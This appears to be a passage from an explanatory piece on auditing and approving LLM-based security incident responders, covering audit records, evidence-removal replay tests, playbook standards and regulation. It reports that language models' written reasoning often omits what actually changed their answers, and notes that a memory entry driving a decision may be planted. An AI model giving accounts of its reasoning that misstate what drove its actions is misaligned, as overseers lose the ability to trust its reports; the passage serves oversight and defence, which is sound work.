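An LLM can also write a reason for each action, but it generates that reason in the same way as the rest of its text, so the reason may not describe what led to the decision. An audit record that lists it as the cause could therefore be wrong.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can leave out something that changed the answer.

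*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit trail that doesn't rely on a language model's own account of its reasoning. The paper cites an argument by Graepel, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, that a model's intermediate steps come from the same process as its answer, so its account may be a story composed afterwards. Reviewers instead check structured records, the decisions of fixed rules and confirmations from physics software. Grosvenor and colleagues are describing their own company's product. A security team could easily adopt the records and rule decisions, but not the physics confirmations, which are the best check, because it has no physics software that can confirm an intrusion.

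The explanation is still useful as a list of things to check. If it mentions a 40-gigabyte transfer, an analyst can find out whether the transfer happened. Whether the transfer caused the decision is a separate question, and the team can test it by removing evidence and running the same version again. Suppose the responder isolates FIN-22 in this many of 20 runs:

| Evidence given to the LLM | Runs that isolate FIN-22 |
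|---|---|
| Everything | 18 |
| Everything except the transfer | 17 |
| Everything except a memory entry about an earlier intrusion | 3 |

The explanation was about the transfer, but the old memory entry had most of the effect on the decision. The team should now check that entry, which may be out of date or planted. Removing one piece of evidence at a time can mislead when either of two pieces is enough to produce the same decision, because removing just one changes nothing. The team should therefore also remove both together. It can run these tests only if it has kept the full evidence and can still use the same model.

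### Who approves an LLM responder

Security has standards for playbooks and incident response, but they don't work like aircraft certification. CACAO, from the standards body OASIS, is a common format for playbooks that different products can read. Version 2.0 (2023) gives each playbook an identifier and creation and modification dates, and lets its author revoke it or sign it digitally. A team could use CACAO for its fallback playbooks and record the identifier in the audit record. The signature shows who signed the playbook and that it hasn't been altered since, but doesn't show whether the playbook is good.

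The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current incident response guidance, SP 800-61 Revision 3, in April 2025. It recommends that organisations record what they do during an investigation and protect the integrity and origin of those records, which fits the audit record above. It allows both software and people to carry out containment, but it does not license an LLM to do so or set a test that an LLM must pass first.

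In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems, which advise against letting LLMs make safety decisions there. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's tools and access, requiring human approval at important points, and testing and monitoring the agent.

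None of these documents makes an authority responsible for approving an LLM responder before a company switches it on. The EU's AI Act places strict duties on some AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but one of its explanatory recitals says components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A responder that only defends a network would therefore normally fall outside that category.

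The company has to act as both applicant and regulator, but it can at least give the two jobs to different people, so that the engineer who wants the new model isn't the one who approves it. The approver should sign a record that states the version number, the incidents and machines that version may handle, and the date the approval expires. The approver also needs enough authority to refuse a new model when its replay results are bad, even if the old one is about to be retired.
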